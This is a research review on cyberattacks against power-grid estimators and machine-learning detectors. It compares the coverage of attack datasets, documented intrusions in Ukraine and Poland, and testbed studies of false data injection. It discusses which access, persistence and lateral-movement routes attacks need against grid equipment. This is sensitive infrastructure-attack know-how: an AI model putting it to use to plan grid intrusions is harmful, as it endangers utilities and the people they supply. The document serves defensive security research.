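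The 55% figure for Reconnaissance and Staging overstates how well the datasets cover the early steps. A dataset can fall in this group because of one kind of early activity, such as a network scan, even if it contains no initial access or lateral movement. Kampourakis and colleagues write that the activity usually appears in isolation, without a continuous path from the office network to the control system.

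The cross-stage figure may also be too high. Kampourakis and colleagues define the category as attacks that cross from the office network into the operational network, but their table caption also includes "multi-stage" scenarios. One of the seven datasets is SWaT, from a water-treatment testbed, and they list its evidence as coming only from Levels 1 and 2, far below the office network. They also cite a 2024 survey by Martins and colleagues that included SWaT and found no realistic attack crossing between the two networks in any of the datasets it covered.

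Some other codes are also questionable. Kampourakis and colleagues code KDDCup99 as OT Disruption and Stage 2, although it is a general network dataset with no industrial equipment. They acknowledge that the coding required interpretation and that errors in the earlier surveys could carry over into theirs. Their coding is less likely to explain the general pattern, because they cite earlier surveys that reached similar conclusions. They report that Dobler and colleagues found 97 types of attack in 32 datasets, with far better coverage of later stages than early ones. Afaq and colleagues found little initial access, execution, persistence or lateral movement. Persistence is therefore rare in the data available for training detectors, although it is common in PLC attack papers.

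False data injection, the most studied attack on state estimation, is also scarce in public smart-grid datasets, according to another survey that Kampourakis and colleagues cite. Researchers testing a detector against it will often have to generate the false readings themselves, which makes it easy to start the experiment with an attacker who can already change the data.

Four of the 41 industrial datasets come from working industrial sites, and Kampourakis and colleagues list no attack tactic for any of those four. The attacks in the other 37 come from testbeds, emulations, simulations or hybrid environments.

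### Five datasets against techniques from energy-sector attacks

Kampourakis and colleagues count broad groups of tactics, while Tory, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, assessed how well five datasets cover the individual techniques that matter to the energy sector. They collected 274 techniques that MITRE associates with selected malware, hacking groups and campaigns, including the attacks on Ukraine's grid, and kept the 94 that a defender could observe in network traffic.

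Two language models, Claude and Gemini, scored each dataset against each technique. They gave a dataset 0.2 points for each of five items it contained: a similar attack, the right network protocol, the right type of environment, the features needed for detection, and more than a token number of examples. Tory and colleagues converted the scores into labels such as full, partial or no coverage, and kept the lower label when the two models' labels differed.

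| Dataset | Source of the data | Mean coverage | Techniques fully covered | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | Simulated power grid | 0.56 | 35 | 32% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Office network | 0.55 | 26 | 72% |
| CIC-Modbus2023 | Simulated substation | 0.52 | 32 | 48% |
| SWaT | Water-treatment testbed | 0.38 | 11 | 62% |
| WADI | Water-distribution testbed | 0.38 | 11 | 62% |

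Lateral movement was one of the main gaps. None of the datasets covered moving through a network using Windows administrative shares, a built-in way to access another computer's files, and they barely covered copying tools between compromised computers. Tory and colleagues consider both techniques important in attacks on energy companies.

Tory and colleagues' numbers are less reliable than their decimal places make them look. A dataset with the right protocol, environment and features would score 0.6 for a technique even if it contained no example of the attack. The models also rated written profiles of the datasets, not the traffic itself, and they disagreed most about Sherlock, the power-grid dataset that ranked first. Tory and colleagues give the overall agreement as 51.9%, but the five rates average 55.1%. They also report that the five datasets together cover 94% of the techniques and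 miss only one, but missing one of 94 would mean 99% coverage.

The restriction to network traffic affects which gaps the study could find. Tory and colleagues removed techniques that defenders detect mainly in a computer's files and settings, where persistence often leaves its traces. The results are therefore more informative about lateral movement than about persistence.

### Grid machine learning without a direct mapping

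The review by Zhang and colleagues covers the relevant papers but doesn't map them onto either framework. It groups attacks on grid machine learning by whether they affect generation, transmission and distribution, or consumption. It also distinguishes attacks on the model, attacks on private data, and attacks on the hardware and software that run the model. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the first kind, which researchers have studied extensively, and leave the other two for future work. Of the three, attacks on the hardware and software most resemble an ordinary intrusion.

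Zhang and colleagues cite past attacks and warnings from utilities as evidence that attackers can get in. This evidence isn't enough to mark a particular paper "argued for", because it doesn't show how an attacker would change the specific readings that the paper's attack uses. Zhang and colleagues also list the feasibility of attacks and the attacker's knowledge among the topics for further research.

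The PLC review is only a limited substitute for a direct mapping. In the neighbouring field it covers, researchers rarely make initial access or lateral movement their main subject. Machine-learning researchers probably do so no more often, because they usually contribute a way of choosing false values, which is further from the intrusion than a PLC attack is.

The PLC review's percentages don't apply to grid machine-learning papers, because the experiments differ. A PLC researcher can buy the controller and change its program on a laboratory bench, which tests whether an attacker with access could make the change, but a machine-learning researcher usually edits a file of readings, which doesn't test whether an attacker could alter them. The PLC review may therefore make academic attacks look more complete than a review of grid machine-learning papers would.

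Coding the papers in Zhang and colleagues' review would be a practical way to start a direct mapping. The examples in the previous section are far too few to replace one. Both machine-learning papers coded in that section, by Chen and colleagues and by Islam and colleagues, assume without justification that the attacker already has access to the system. Even if only 22% of the literature made this assumption, two randomly chosen papers would both make it about one time in twenty. If 30 randomly chosen papers all made it, a reviewer could say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the literature does.

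## Initial access, persistence and lateral movement

Six of the eleven "assumed" marks in the table of three coded papers are for initial access, persistence or lateral movement. How much these omissions matter depends on the attack. Making a model misread one signal takes far less access than showing operators a false picture of the grid for an afternoon.

### Initial access

To attack a grid model, an intruder needs a foothold from which to reach the model's data. The foothold could be an office computer, a substation, the telecommunications network between sites or an outside company that supplies weather data. An intruder in a substation has easy access to a few of the readings but not to the others. An intruder in the office network has no immediate access to live readings but can look for passwords, network plans and engineering files.

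Papers on grid machine learning usually assume a starting condition instead of describing this stage. Islam and colleagues, for example, assume "compromised sensors", a phrase that covers most of Stage 1. That condition can result from very different break-ins. An attacker with ten compromised sensors may have tampered with each one by hand or broken into one computer that collects readings from all ten, so a utility can't tell from the number of compromised sensors which defence to improve.

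### Persistence

How long the attacker needs access depends on what the attack does to the model:

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | How long |
|---|---|---|
| One altered input | Write access to that input | Once |
| Repeated evasion | Write access to the same inputs | Every measurement cycle for as long as the deception lasts |
| Poisoning data as it arrives | Write access to readings or labels | Throughout the collection of the training data, or a large part of it |
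| Poisoning stored data | Write access to the archive | Once, before training |
| Learning a model by queries | A way to submit inputs and read the outputs | Until the attacker has enough answers |

Repeated evasion is demanding because the control centre keeps collecting new readings. At NIST's example intervals of 5 and 60 seconds, falsifying ten meters for an hour takes 7,200 and 600 false values respectively. A lapse can expose the attack. If the attacker on the toy grid loses control of the third meter, the readings change from (0.15, 0.15, 0.30) to (0.15, 0.15, 0.20), and the length of the residual jumps from zero to about 0.058, which is more than a single faulty meter caused in the earlier example.

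A fixed offset in each meter would spare the attacker these constant updates, but only if the estimator is linear.

The access a poisoning attack requires depends on whether the attacker changes the data before or after the utility stores it. Suppose engineers train a forecasting model on a year of hourly readings, 8,760 per meter, and the attacker wants to falsify 5% of them. Changing 438 readings per meter as they arrive takes more than 18 days of continuous access, or much longer if the attacker spreads the changes over the year to make them less conspicuous. An attacker who can edit the archive could make the same changes in one session. In both cases, the poisoning has no effect until the engineers train the model, and the attacker may not know when that will be.

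An attacker can copy a model by querying it with many inputs and training a new model on the input-output pairs. If each query requires falsifying one polling cycle, 10,000 queries take about 14 hours at 5-second intervals and about a week at 60-second intervals. The attacker also has to see the outputs. A detector's verdicts appear on control-centre screens or in logs, so someone who can write false readings at a substation may have to break into the control centre as well. Many queries to a detector will also set off alarms. Training a substitute model, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids these problems but requires suitable data.

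Long access gives defenders more chances to find the intruder. If defenders had a 1% chance of finding an intruder each day, the intruder would have an 81% chance of staying hidden for three weeks but only about a 2.5% chance of staying hidden for a year. Real discovery rates vary, and an intruder who does nothing for months may be hard to find. Still, two attacks with the same effect on a model may have very different chances of success if one needs much longer access.

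Papers rarely include a step that corresponds to persistence. In an experiment, altering the ten-thousandth reading is no harder than altering the first, because both are rows in the same file. A paper can at least state how many cycles its attack covers and whether the attacker has to respond to new readings during that time. A coder can then tell whether the attack needs persistence, even if the paper doesn't explain how the attacker would achieve it.

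### Lateral movement

Whether the attacker has to move between systems depends on where the foothold is and where the data can be changed. There are four main places:

| Where the attacker changes the data | Measurements within reach | Boundary to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Field device | One sensor's readings, or one substation's at an RTU | The substation's fence or its remote-access connection |
| Communication link | Everything the link carries, from one substation or several | The link's own protection, or that of the telecommunications network around it |
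| Control-centre server | Up to all of the live readings | The buffer segment between the office and operational networks, or the connections from field sites |
| Data archive | Up to all of the stored readings, but no live ones | The buffer segment's outer firewall, and the inner one if the archive is in the control network |

The coder therefore learns little from the number of readings an attack has to change without knowing where they come from. Sen, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation of multi-stage attack and defense mechanisms in smart grids*, calculated false readings for a medium-voltage model grid. One injection raised the reading at one substation by 3 MW and had to change five measurements to stay consistent: the power at that substation and two neighbours, and the flow on the two lines between them. To change these readings in the field, an attacker would probably have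 to control equipment at two or three sites, rather than one control-centre server.

The archive is the easiest of the four to overlook. A historian server in the buffer segment is closer to the office network than the control servers are, and it holds readings from the whole grid. An attacker could poison training data there but would have difficulty deceiving a live estimator, which takes its readings from elsewhere. Engineers may also copy training data to an office computer or a cloud service. An attacker could then poison the model without entering the operational network, so lateral movement into it would be "not needed".

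Papers usually express the attacker's reach as a number or percentage of sensors, which omits how those sensors are distributed across substations. In a hypothetical grid with 100 substations and ten sensors at each, an attacker who controls 30% of the sensors could control every sensor at 30 substations or three sensors at all 100. The second case requires access to more than three times as many sites. Reporting the number of sites as well as sensors would make the percentages in attack papers easier to compare, without requiring researchers to model an intrusion.

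### Access in four real campaigns

Public reports describe four campaigns against power companies in enough detail to map them onto the two frameworks. The main account of the December 2015 attack in Ukraine is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's threat-sharing centre. *Anatomy of an Attack* (Slowik, 2018) reconstructs the December 2016 attack. The security company Mandiant investigated the October 2022 attack and describes it in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023).

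The attacks of 29 December 2025 in Poland are the best documented. CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity response teams, described most of them in its January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Its investigation of a second heat and power plant took more than three months, and it published the results that August in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

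| Incident | Entry route (Initial Access) | Time inside (Persistence) | Route to the operational network (Lateral Movement) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Emails with malicious attachments to staff at distribution companies | About six months or more | Stolen passwords and the companies' own remote-access connections | About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours |
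| Ukraine, December 2016 | Uncertain | Uncertain | A database server from which the intruders could run commands in the control network | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Uncertain; first trace on an internet-facing server | About four months, with up to three on the control system | A host computer that ran the substation control software | A power outage |
| Poland, December 2025: wind and solar sites | Internet-facing remote-access devices without a second login factor | At least three weeks at some sites | Administrator rights on the entry device, which also separated the site's networks | Grid operators lost contact with at least 30 sites; generation continued |
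| Poland, December 2025: large heat and power plant | An internet-facing remote-access device | Part of late 2025; earlier activity from March to July may have been someone else's | Interest in control-system computers, but no reported attack on control equipment | Attempted destruction of data, largely blocked by security software |
| Poland, December 2025: smaller heat and power plant | A wind farm's remote-access device | 11 days in the plant's network | A grid operator's private cellular network | A steam turbine and a water-treatment system stopped; customers kept their heat and electricity |

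Most of the times in the table are minimums, because investigators can only date the traces they find. In Poland, the intruders reset the wind and solar sites' remote-access devices to factory settings, which erased logs and slowed the recovery. At the smaller plant, the operators also accidentally deleted logs when they restored their controllers from backups.

Persistence in the Polish cases was mostly simple. CERT Polska codes it in ATT&CK for ICS as Valid Accounts, because the intruders used accounts that came with the equipment. Many of the devices still had their default passwords, so the intruders didn't need a backdoor to return. They made more effort at a manufacturing company they attacked the same day, where they set up weekly scripts on a firewall to steal a privileged user's password so that a routine password change would not lock them out.

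This persistence differs from the altered firmware that PLC researchers study. A paper whose attacker has to return to many sites could cite the Polish case if its target uses comparable equipment and accounts. A coder who reuses CERT Polska's mapping should match entries by name, because the mapping uses technique names from before version 19 and gives two different techniques the same ID.

The smaller Polish plant is the most informative case for lateral movement. Grid operators in Poland typically require a wind farm's control traffic to pass through a serial link, which makes it harder for an attacker to move from a compromised farm into the operator's network. This farm met the requirement, but its cellular router had a second connection, for administration, that the rule did not cover. The intruders used that connection to enter the private network that links the grid operator to its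 remote sites.

Any device on that network could contact any other. The intruders scanned it from 18 December and found a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its default password and was also connected to the plant's control network. Through this controller, they crossed from one company's network directly into the plant's control network, bypassing the plant's offices and main firewall. They also tried to log in to that firewall from the inside, but failed.

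CERT Polska says surveys showed that this configuration was common in Poland, and believes the same is true in other countries. It knows of no earlier attack through a private cellular network. When the turbine stopped, plant staff first suspected a mistake by maintenance contractors on site and reported the event only for information. Investigators might never have looked for an intruder without the other attacks that day.

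### Whether the intruders falsified a model's inputs

None of the reports describes an intruder altering the inputs of a state estimator or a learned model. In the Ukrainian attacks, the intruders used or imitated the control system's own commands to open circuit breakers. In Poland, the intruders mostly disabled equipment. CERT Polska's ATT&CK mapping for the January report lists Loss of View and Loss of Control among the effects, but not Manipulation of View.

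The closest example comes from the 2016 malware, which could send a misleading device status, according to MITRE's catalogue. This might have confused operators about the state of protective equipment. The misleading status is a form of false data, but much simpler than a set of readings that satisfies a = Hc.

These reports don't mention false readings that pass the residual test, but that is only moderate evidence that nobody tried to inject them. Such readings are meant to go unnoticed, and intruders destroyed logs in several of the Polish cases. However, the reported events can account for the observed effects without any falsified measurements.

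The Polish case supports an assumption often made in false data injection papers, that the attacker controls many RTUs. At the wind and solar sites, the intruders had enough control over many RTUs to replace their firmware or delete their files, and an attacker who wanted to falsify readings from those sites would start with the same control. But the intruders only needed to make the devices fail, which requires no knowledge of the surrounding grid and no coordination between sites. The sites were connection points for renewable generation, and CERT Polska reports that even losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish power system at the time. A coder could accept the case as support for assuming access to RTUs at similar sites, but not access to a transmission company's substations.

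Access to the private cellular network would not be enough either. The network carried traffic between RTUs and the grid operator's control system, but an intruder who can contact devices on a network can't necessarily intercept the traffic between them.

Four campaigns are too few to estimate how often attackers use any particular route. None of the four involved falsified model inputs, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with as many as 53% of all campaigns using them, at 95% confidence. The sample is also far from random, because investigators in both countries were already alert to sabotage, and analysts attribute all three Ukrainian attacks to the same group, Sandworm. A paper should cite the table only as evidence that a route is possible, not that it is common.

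### A database attack on a testbed

Two academic studies cover more of the intrusion than the papers coded earlier. The first, a case study by Al Homoud, follows a false value from a utility's database to a generator. It used four virtual machines, connected to a simulated nine-bus grid, to represent a utility's control centre, a generating site, the buffer segment and a balancing authority, the organisation that keeps supply and demand equal across a region.

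The study's overview diagram lists initial access among the implemented steps, but in the text, both initial access and the move from the office network to the segment that holds the database are assumed to have already happened. The experiment begins when the intruder gets past the database's login page and changes the stored output of one generator from 126 to 175 MW.

The rest of the attack needs no further break-in. The utility's server reads the false value and reports it to the balancing authority as usual. Software there calculates a new target for the generator:

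new target = reported output − 2 × area control error × the generator's share

The area control error measures how far the region's frequency and its power exchanges with neighbours are from their planned values. It was close to zero in the experiment, so the formula returned roughly the reported output. A false report that the generator was producing 175 MW therefore led the system to send it a genuine instruction to produce 175 MW.

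The case study labels the reporting step "lateral movement", but only false data reaches the balancing authority. The attacker never controls its computers, so a coder should record a false reporting message instead. The experiment also used an unencrypted connection between the two organisations, but encryption would have made no difference to this attack because the utility's own server sent the false value.

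Only editing a file of readings would not have produced two of the findings. First, a false value can cross from one organisation to another over a trusted connection and become a command within minutes. Second, the intrusion left traces before the generator received that command. Eight of about 3,300 recorded network packets triggered an alert, and all eight came from the break-in to the database. Al Homoud assumed that nobody responded, to study the worst case. The detection rules were written for this kind of attack and treated any traffic from certain addresses to the database's web page as suspicious, so the result is weak evidence of how well a utility would detect an unfamiliar intrusion.

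The physical result is less reliable. After the command, the simulated frequency fell to almost 0 Hz, rose above 100 Hz and never settled, and the simulation broke down. The model lacked the controls that normally hold a generator's frequency steady. The researchers then revised the model's generation control and raised the same generator's output from 178 to 200 MW, and the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.017 Hz. The second change was smaller, but the contrast suggests that the missing controls contributed more to the first collapse than the attack did.

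### Simulated movement through a network

Sen and colleagues concentrate on the attacker's movement between systems, which Al Homoud assumes. They built a simulation of a power grid and its communication network, and modelled the attacker on ATT&CK for ICS and the phases of real campaigns. A program calculates which devices the attacker could reach from each foothold, given the weaknesses assigned to each device and the firewall rules between devices.

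The study compared four scenarios. In the first, the attacker starts at an office workstation, passes through the buffer segment and the operators' screens, and sends commands to an RTU. In the second, the attacker gets in through a remote-access connection and can also move laterally among the control-centre systems, because the rules there are looser. The other two scenarios start at an RTU. In one, the firewalls keep the attacker out of the control centre but allow RTUs to contact each other, so the attacker can spread to more of them. In the other, the RTUs can't contact each other, and the attacker can't get beyond the first device.

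The last two scenarios differ in whether the private network lets any device contact any other. Intruders in Poland found a network with this weakness a year after the study appeared, and CERT Polska now recommends isolating such devices from each other. Isolation also limits false data injection. An attacker confined to one RTU could not make the five coordinated changes that Sen and colleagues calculated for their 3 MW injection, unless that RTU handled all five readings. The same mathematical attack could therefore be possible at one utility and impossible at another with an identical grid and estimator.

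Sen and colleagues did not test that connection directly. They ran the false data injection as a separate experiment on a different model and assumed the attacker already controlled the RTUs, which they acknowledge "may not hold in a secure grid environment". One set of false readings hid an overload and another showed one that did not exist, and this influenced a program that played the grid operator. The injections passed the residual test by design, but a person might have noticed them. In the first, the reading at a neighbouring substation changed from 0.272 to −1.414 MW, as if the flow of power there had reversed.

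The table compares the two studies using the five marks:

| Step | Al Homoud | Sen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First foothold | Assumed: complete before the experiment starts | Assumed: chosen for each scenario |
| Keeping the foothold | Not needed: the attack takes minutes | Assumed: the script installs malware, but nothing tests whether it would last |
| Reaching other systems | Assumed: office network to database | Emulated: simulated firewall rules decide |
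| Writing false values | Emulated: executed on a test database | Assumed: researchers edited the simulated readings |
| Effect on the grid | Emulated | Emulated |

The "emulated" attacks here differ in how much of the intrusion was actually carried out. The intruder in Al Homoud's study sent real messages to working database software, which could have rejected them. Sen and colleagues only simulated break-ins. When they generated data for training detectors, a break-in succeeded if a random number fell below an estimated success rate. This is enough to compare network layouts, but not to show that a given device is vulnerable.

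In the laboratory, the researchers connected solar inverters, batteries and electrical loads to a small control system, and cut its communications by spoofing network addresses and flooding devices with traffic. The simulation reproduced the results well. The researchers didn't falsify a measurement or move an attacker through a network in any of these laboratory tests, although they claim in their conclusion that they replicated false data injection in both the laboratory and the simulation.

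Simulating the attacks let Sen and colleagues test how an active defender affects the training of machine-learning attack detectors, which a fixed dataset could not show. They trained detectors on alerts from 29 simulated attacks and tested them on the next 21. Detectors trained on attacks against an active defender did better than those trained on unopposed attacks, probably because blocked attackers had to try other routes and left more varied traces. All the attacks came from the same simulator, so the advantage might not carry over to real intruders. The scores also need checking, because the results table lists the best detector with 100% accuracy even though it missed about 11% of attacks.

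## Tool development and testing

An intruder who can alter a grid's data must still work out which values to write and test a way of writing them. This work makes up the first two phases of Stage 2 of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain. An academic paper usually contributes an algorithm that calculates the altered values and a simulation of their effect. To use these in a real attack, an attacker also needs a correct model of the particular grid and a way to deliver the values on time and in the right format. The values must agree with measurements the attacker doesn't control, and their effect must last after operators respond.

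### From an algorithm to a working capability

The toy grid can illustrate the effect of an attacker's outdated model. Suppose the utility changes a line, so that the third meter reports 1.5 times the angle instead of twice. If the true angle is 0.1, the readings are (0.1, 0.1, 0.15). An attacker who still has the old H adds (0.05, 0.05, 0.10), and the control centre receives (0.15, 0.15, 0.25). No single angle fits these readings, and the length of the residual rises from zero to about 0.017.

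That residual is only slightly larger than the 0.0135 that noise caused in the earlier example, so the injection might still pass. But the residual grows in proportion to the injection. If the attacker tried to move the angle by 0.2 instead of 0.05, the residual would reach about 0.069. When the attacker's model is wrong, the alarm threshold therefore limits how far they can move the estimate.

Delivering an algorithm's output to grid equipment is a separate problem. The output is a list of numbers, but the equipment exchanges messages that also carry addresses and often time stamps, and manufacturers organise the data in their devices differently. A correct value in the wrong place, or one that arrives a cycle late, can spoil a coordinated injection.

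Researchers can avoid the problem of conflicting measurements by assuming the attacker controls all of them. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) assumes in most of its experiments that every phasor measurement unit is under attack, so no genuine readings from these sensors remain to contradict the false ones. In one set of experiments, the attacker controls only some of the measurements, which is closer to what an intruder at a few substations would control.

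### When the control centre responds

Earlier researchers designed false readings that made demand appear to move from one place to another. In their simple model of how operators schedule generation, the resulting schedule overloaded a chosen line.

Many control centres are more cautious and use software that runs a contingency analysis for each important component, then looks for the cheapest schedule that would keep the grid within its limits after any one loss, a standard called N-1 reliability. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the older attack design against such software on a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid.

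The attack targeted the most heavily loaded branch, a transformer at about 77% of its capacity. The attacker's calculation predicted an overload at every attack size tested, but the actual flow through the transformer didn't change. In the simple model, the transformer was already at its limit, so when its load appeared to fall, the model scheduled more power through it. In the realistic software, the transformer was below its limit, and the false demand did not change the schedule. Tests on the five most heavily loaded branches gave similar results.

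Chu and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knew the utility's full scheduling procedure, including its emergency line ratings, reserve rules and how fast each generator can change its output. They concede that this assumption may be impractical. Even with this knowledge, the new attacks caused overloads only if the attacker also physically disconnected a component, and they required control over a large share of the measurements.

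These results come from one synthetic grid and concern one kind of goal, so they don't rule out overloads elsewhere. But they show that an attacker with a perfect electrical model can still fail by misjudging how the utility schedules its generators. A coder should therefore record knowledge of generator scheduling as an attack requirement, separate from knowledge of H.

### Does a standard test grid count as validation?

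The validation phase calls for tests on "similar or identically configured systems", but Assante and Lee don't define "similar", so a researcher could argue that a standard test grid qualifies.

Testing attacks in simulation on standard grids has some advantages. The proof by Liu and colleagues holds for any grid with a linear estimator, so a simulation only has to confirm that the program works as proved. Standard grids are public, so other researchers can repeat the test, which they could not do with a utility's confidential model. Publishing an attack tuned to a real utility would also be dangerous. Simulations can also produce results unfavorable to the attacker, as those of Chu and colleagues did.

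A standard test grid has no devices, message formats or scheduling rules, which often determine whether an attack works. According to Assante and Lee, Stuxnet acted only on a server connected to particular controllers, and only under other specific conditions. Its developers would have learned little about whether it would work at Natanz by testing it on a generic industrial process.

Testing an attack on a standard grid therefore shows whether it works in principle, but not whether it would work against a real installation. Such a test is enough to support a claim that a type of estimator or detector has a weakness, especially if the weakness appears on several grids, but not a claim that an attacker could overload a utility's lines.

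### Grades of testing

Between a file of readings and a copy of the victim's system there are several intermediate kinds of test:

| Test | What the researchers run | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Offline data | Altered values go into the software, and nothing acts on the output | Delivery, and everything that happens after the false output |
| Closed-loop simulation | The output leads to an action that changes the simulated grid | Real devices may reject or delay the false data |
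| Hardware in the loop | Real equipment exchanges signals with a simulation | The victim may have other equipment or settings |
| Matching installation | The same equipment, software and settings as the victim's | Staff may respond unexpectedly |

*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* uses generated data from four standard grids with 14 to 118 buses. It adds power profiles from Duquesne Light Company, a utility in Pittsburgh, to make the readings vary as they might in a real city. Adding these profiles doesn't test whether a real device would accept a false reading.

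*Time-Stepped Cyber-Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks* (Tossa, Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 14-bus grid through a 24-hour demand cycle and recorded the true and reported voltages at each step. False data injection made the two differ considerably. Simulating a whole day shows how an attack behaves as demand changes, but it closes the loop only if false readings lead to an action that affects the grid. Chu and colleagues closed the loop in their simulation by applying the schedule based on false data to the real demand and calculating the resulting flows.

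Researchers use the term "hardware in the loop" for quite different arrangements. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) runs a 39-bus grid on a real-time simulator, which sends phasor readings in the industry's standard format to software that manages them. In each scenario, which lasts at most 20 seconds, demand suddenly changes by 800 MW (13% of the total) for about 3.3 seconds. The attacker injects false data at one-second intervals. A person would hardly have time to respond, so the test concerns automatic controls.

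*Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems* (2026) uses a physical protection relay and limits the test to a single bay, the part of a substation that serves one line, to avoid modeling the wider grid. An amplifier turns precalculated waveforms into real currents and voltages, and the relay's signal to open a breaker goes back to the amplifier. This setup can show whether industrial equipment acts on false data.

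More hardware doesn't always make the evidence stronger. Chu and colleagues used simulation to find a scheduling problem that a relay test could not have uncovered, although their simulation could not have shown whether a relay would accept a false message. A coder should record which parts of the test were real, because the label "hardware in the loop" doesn't identify them.

### A two-stage attack on a laboratory substation

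In a 2024 case study, researchers carried out a longer sequence of steps on real equipment. They used a laboratory version of a digital substation, where devices share measurements and commands over a network. It contained a commercial gateway, protection relay, bay controller, time servers and network switches, with a test program in place of the control room. The researchers assumed that the attacker already had local access, perhaps with an insider's help.

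The first stage was reconnaissance. The researchers first listened to traffic, then actively probed the network, accepting a higher risk of discovery at each step. They learned which devices were present and how they communicated.

In the second stage, the researchers attacked two parts of the system. One experiment disrupted the shared clock signal that keeps the devices synchronised. The first method failed because a network switch did not pass on the false signals. The second method silenced the genuine time sources, and the protection relay and other devices went into a blocked state in which they ignored incoming messages. The other experiment targeted the link to the control room. The gateway accepted a false breaker command, and the researchers then interrupted the link so that the control room repeatedly lost contact.

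The researchers argue that operating a breaker while its protection is blocked could damage equipment, and that attacking several substations at once could cause outages. At one point they refer to "severe damage to the system". Their evidence is limited to a blocked relay, an accepted command and a broken connection, so damage and outages are possible but not demonstrated.

The failure of the first method is good evidence for testing on real equipment, because a simulation with an idealised switch might have let the false signals through. The researchers could also try again on the system they were attacking, whereas a real attacker would need a separate copy or would risk the victim seeing a failed attempt. They conclude that work based only on simulation can't provide the insights needed to identify vulnerabilities. That conclusion is too strong, since a simulation exposed a serious flaw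 in the older overload attacks.

They also found that the conventional kill chain fits isolated control networks poorly, because without an outside connection an attacker can't steer malware remotely or send stolen data out. Their version has nine steps, including carrying data out by hand and bringing in the finished tool on a later visit, and the attacker can repeat steps.

These changes suit Stuxnet, which probably entered its target on removable media or an engineer's laptop, but they suit the more recent campaigns less well. The researchers write that first access to such systems is more commonly physical, yet the known entry routes in Ukraine and Poland were remote. Like the TU Delft chain, their chain has no separate phase for testing.

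### Custom software and existing functions in Ukraine

Sandworm's attacks on Ukraine's grid show how much the need for new software can vary. In 2015 the intruders opened breakers by hand through the operators' screens. A year later they used Industroyer, which *Detection Engineering in Industrial Control Systems* (McFail, Hanna and Rebori-Carretero, 2021) describes as a modular framework with separate components for different industrial protocols.

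Salazar, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Two Industroyers*, ran the malware in an emulated grid network and tried one of its components on real protection devices. The component had several bugs and departed from the protocol standards. It could operate switches on one manufacturer's device when that device was in test mode, but it did not work reliably on another manufacturer's devices. Salazar and colleagues infer that the attackers either built the component for laboratory equipment or knew that the target substation had left a device in test mode.

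The attackers had apparently tested Industroyer only on equipment they knew the victim used. This is close to what Assante and Lee mean by validation, and it explains how badly written software could still cause a blackout. Academic attacks, by contrast, tend to use methods that apply to many grids but haven't been tested on any particular utility's equipment.

A tool built this way doesn't transfer easily. Industroyer, for example, had no component for DNP3, a protocol common in the United States. McFail and colleagues studied how similar behaviour might appear in North America and developed some of their detection methods for DNP3.

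In April 2022 Sandworm tried to cause another blackout with a new version, Industroyer2. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, identifies the target as a regional Ukrainian energy provider. Industroyer2 was a single program that used only one protocol, and it followed the standard more closely than its predecessor. The attackers had hard-coded the targets, so they must have known the utility's equipment in detail before they finished the program. Salazar and colleagues guess that they hard-coded the targets in haste because of the war, since any change of target would have meant rebuilding the program.

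Even software that works on every device may not produce the intended effect. Salazar and colleagues also simulated attacks on a model of a North American grid with more than 5,000 buses. Opening all of a company's breakers did not always cause a blackout, because the attack sometimes disconnected roughly equal amounts of generation and demand.

Six months after Industroyer2, the intruders used no custom grid malware. MITRE ATT&CK's *2022 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2024) records that they sent unauthorized commands from the utility's own control system. In Mandiant's report on the incident, Proska and colleagues explain that the intruders used a program that came with the control software. Mandiant could not recover the commands, but an unplanned outage followed.

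Proska and colleagues think this approach probably saved the attackers time and resources. They estimate that the control system part of the attack may have taken as little as two months to develop. The estimate is rough because it relies on one file's date and on when the intruders seem to have reached the control system. The file was ready about two and a half weeks before the attack, which coincided with missile strikes, so the intruders may have been waiting for the right moment.

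An attack can be practical even if the paper describing it presents no finished tool. If the attacker can use functions that the system already has, a coder can mark the development of new software "not needed". Al Homoud's intruder, for example, only had to change a number in a database. The attacker must still learn how the system's functions affect the particular grid, so the mark for testing doesn't change.

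The Ukrainian cases support this argument best for attacks that send commands, because control systems normally send commands. An attacker who wants to send coordinated false readings would probably have to build and test something new.

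## When the omitted stages change what an evaluation shows

Papers on attacks against grid models often leave out the break-in, the prolonged access and the testing that a real attack would need. These omissions make an evaluation flawed only if a missing stage matters to what the researchers claim.

A paper might claim that a model has a weakness, that one model resists attacks better than another, or that a utility faces a serious risk. A claim about risk depends on every stage of the attack. The other two claims can hold even if the paper omits the early stages, unless the attacker's access affects how well the attack on the model works.

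### Whether researchers may assume a breach

Security researchers routinely assume that some defences have already failed, so that they can test one defence without first defeating the others. If a grid model is reliable only until an attacker reaches its inputs, operators would want to know that before an attack.

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, make this kind of assumption. They discuss machine-learning models that look for intrusions in network traffic, and they assume that the attacker already controls at least one device inside the network. They then ask what else the attacker would need, under five headings:

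- access to the training data
- knowledge of the features, the properties of the traffic that the model uses
- knowledge of the trained model
- feedback from the model on inputs the attacker has chosen
- the ability to change the features directly, or only the traffic behind them

The attacker they consider most realistic knows some of the features, has no training data or feedback, and can change only the traffic. They say attacks that require the trained model or the training data are unrealistic in most cases, because organisations protect the computers that hold them. They base these ratings on arguments about how companies usually set up their networks, not on attempted break-ins.

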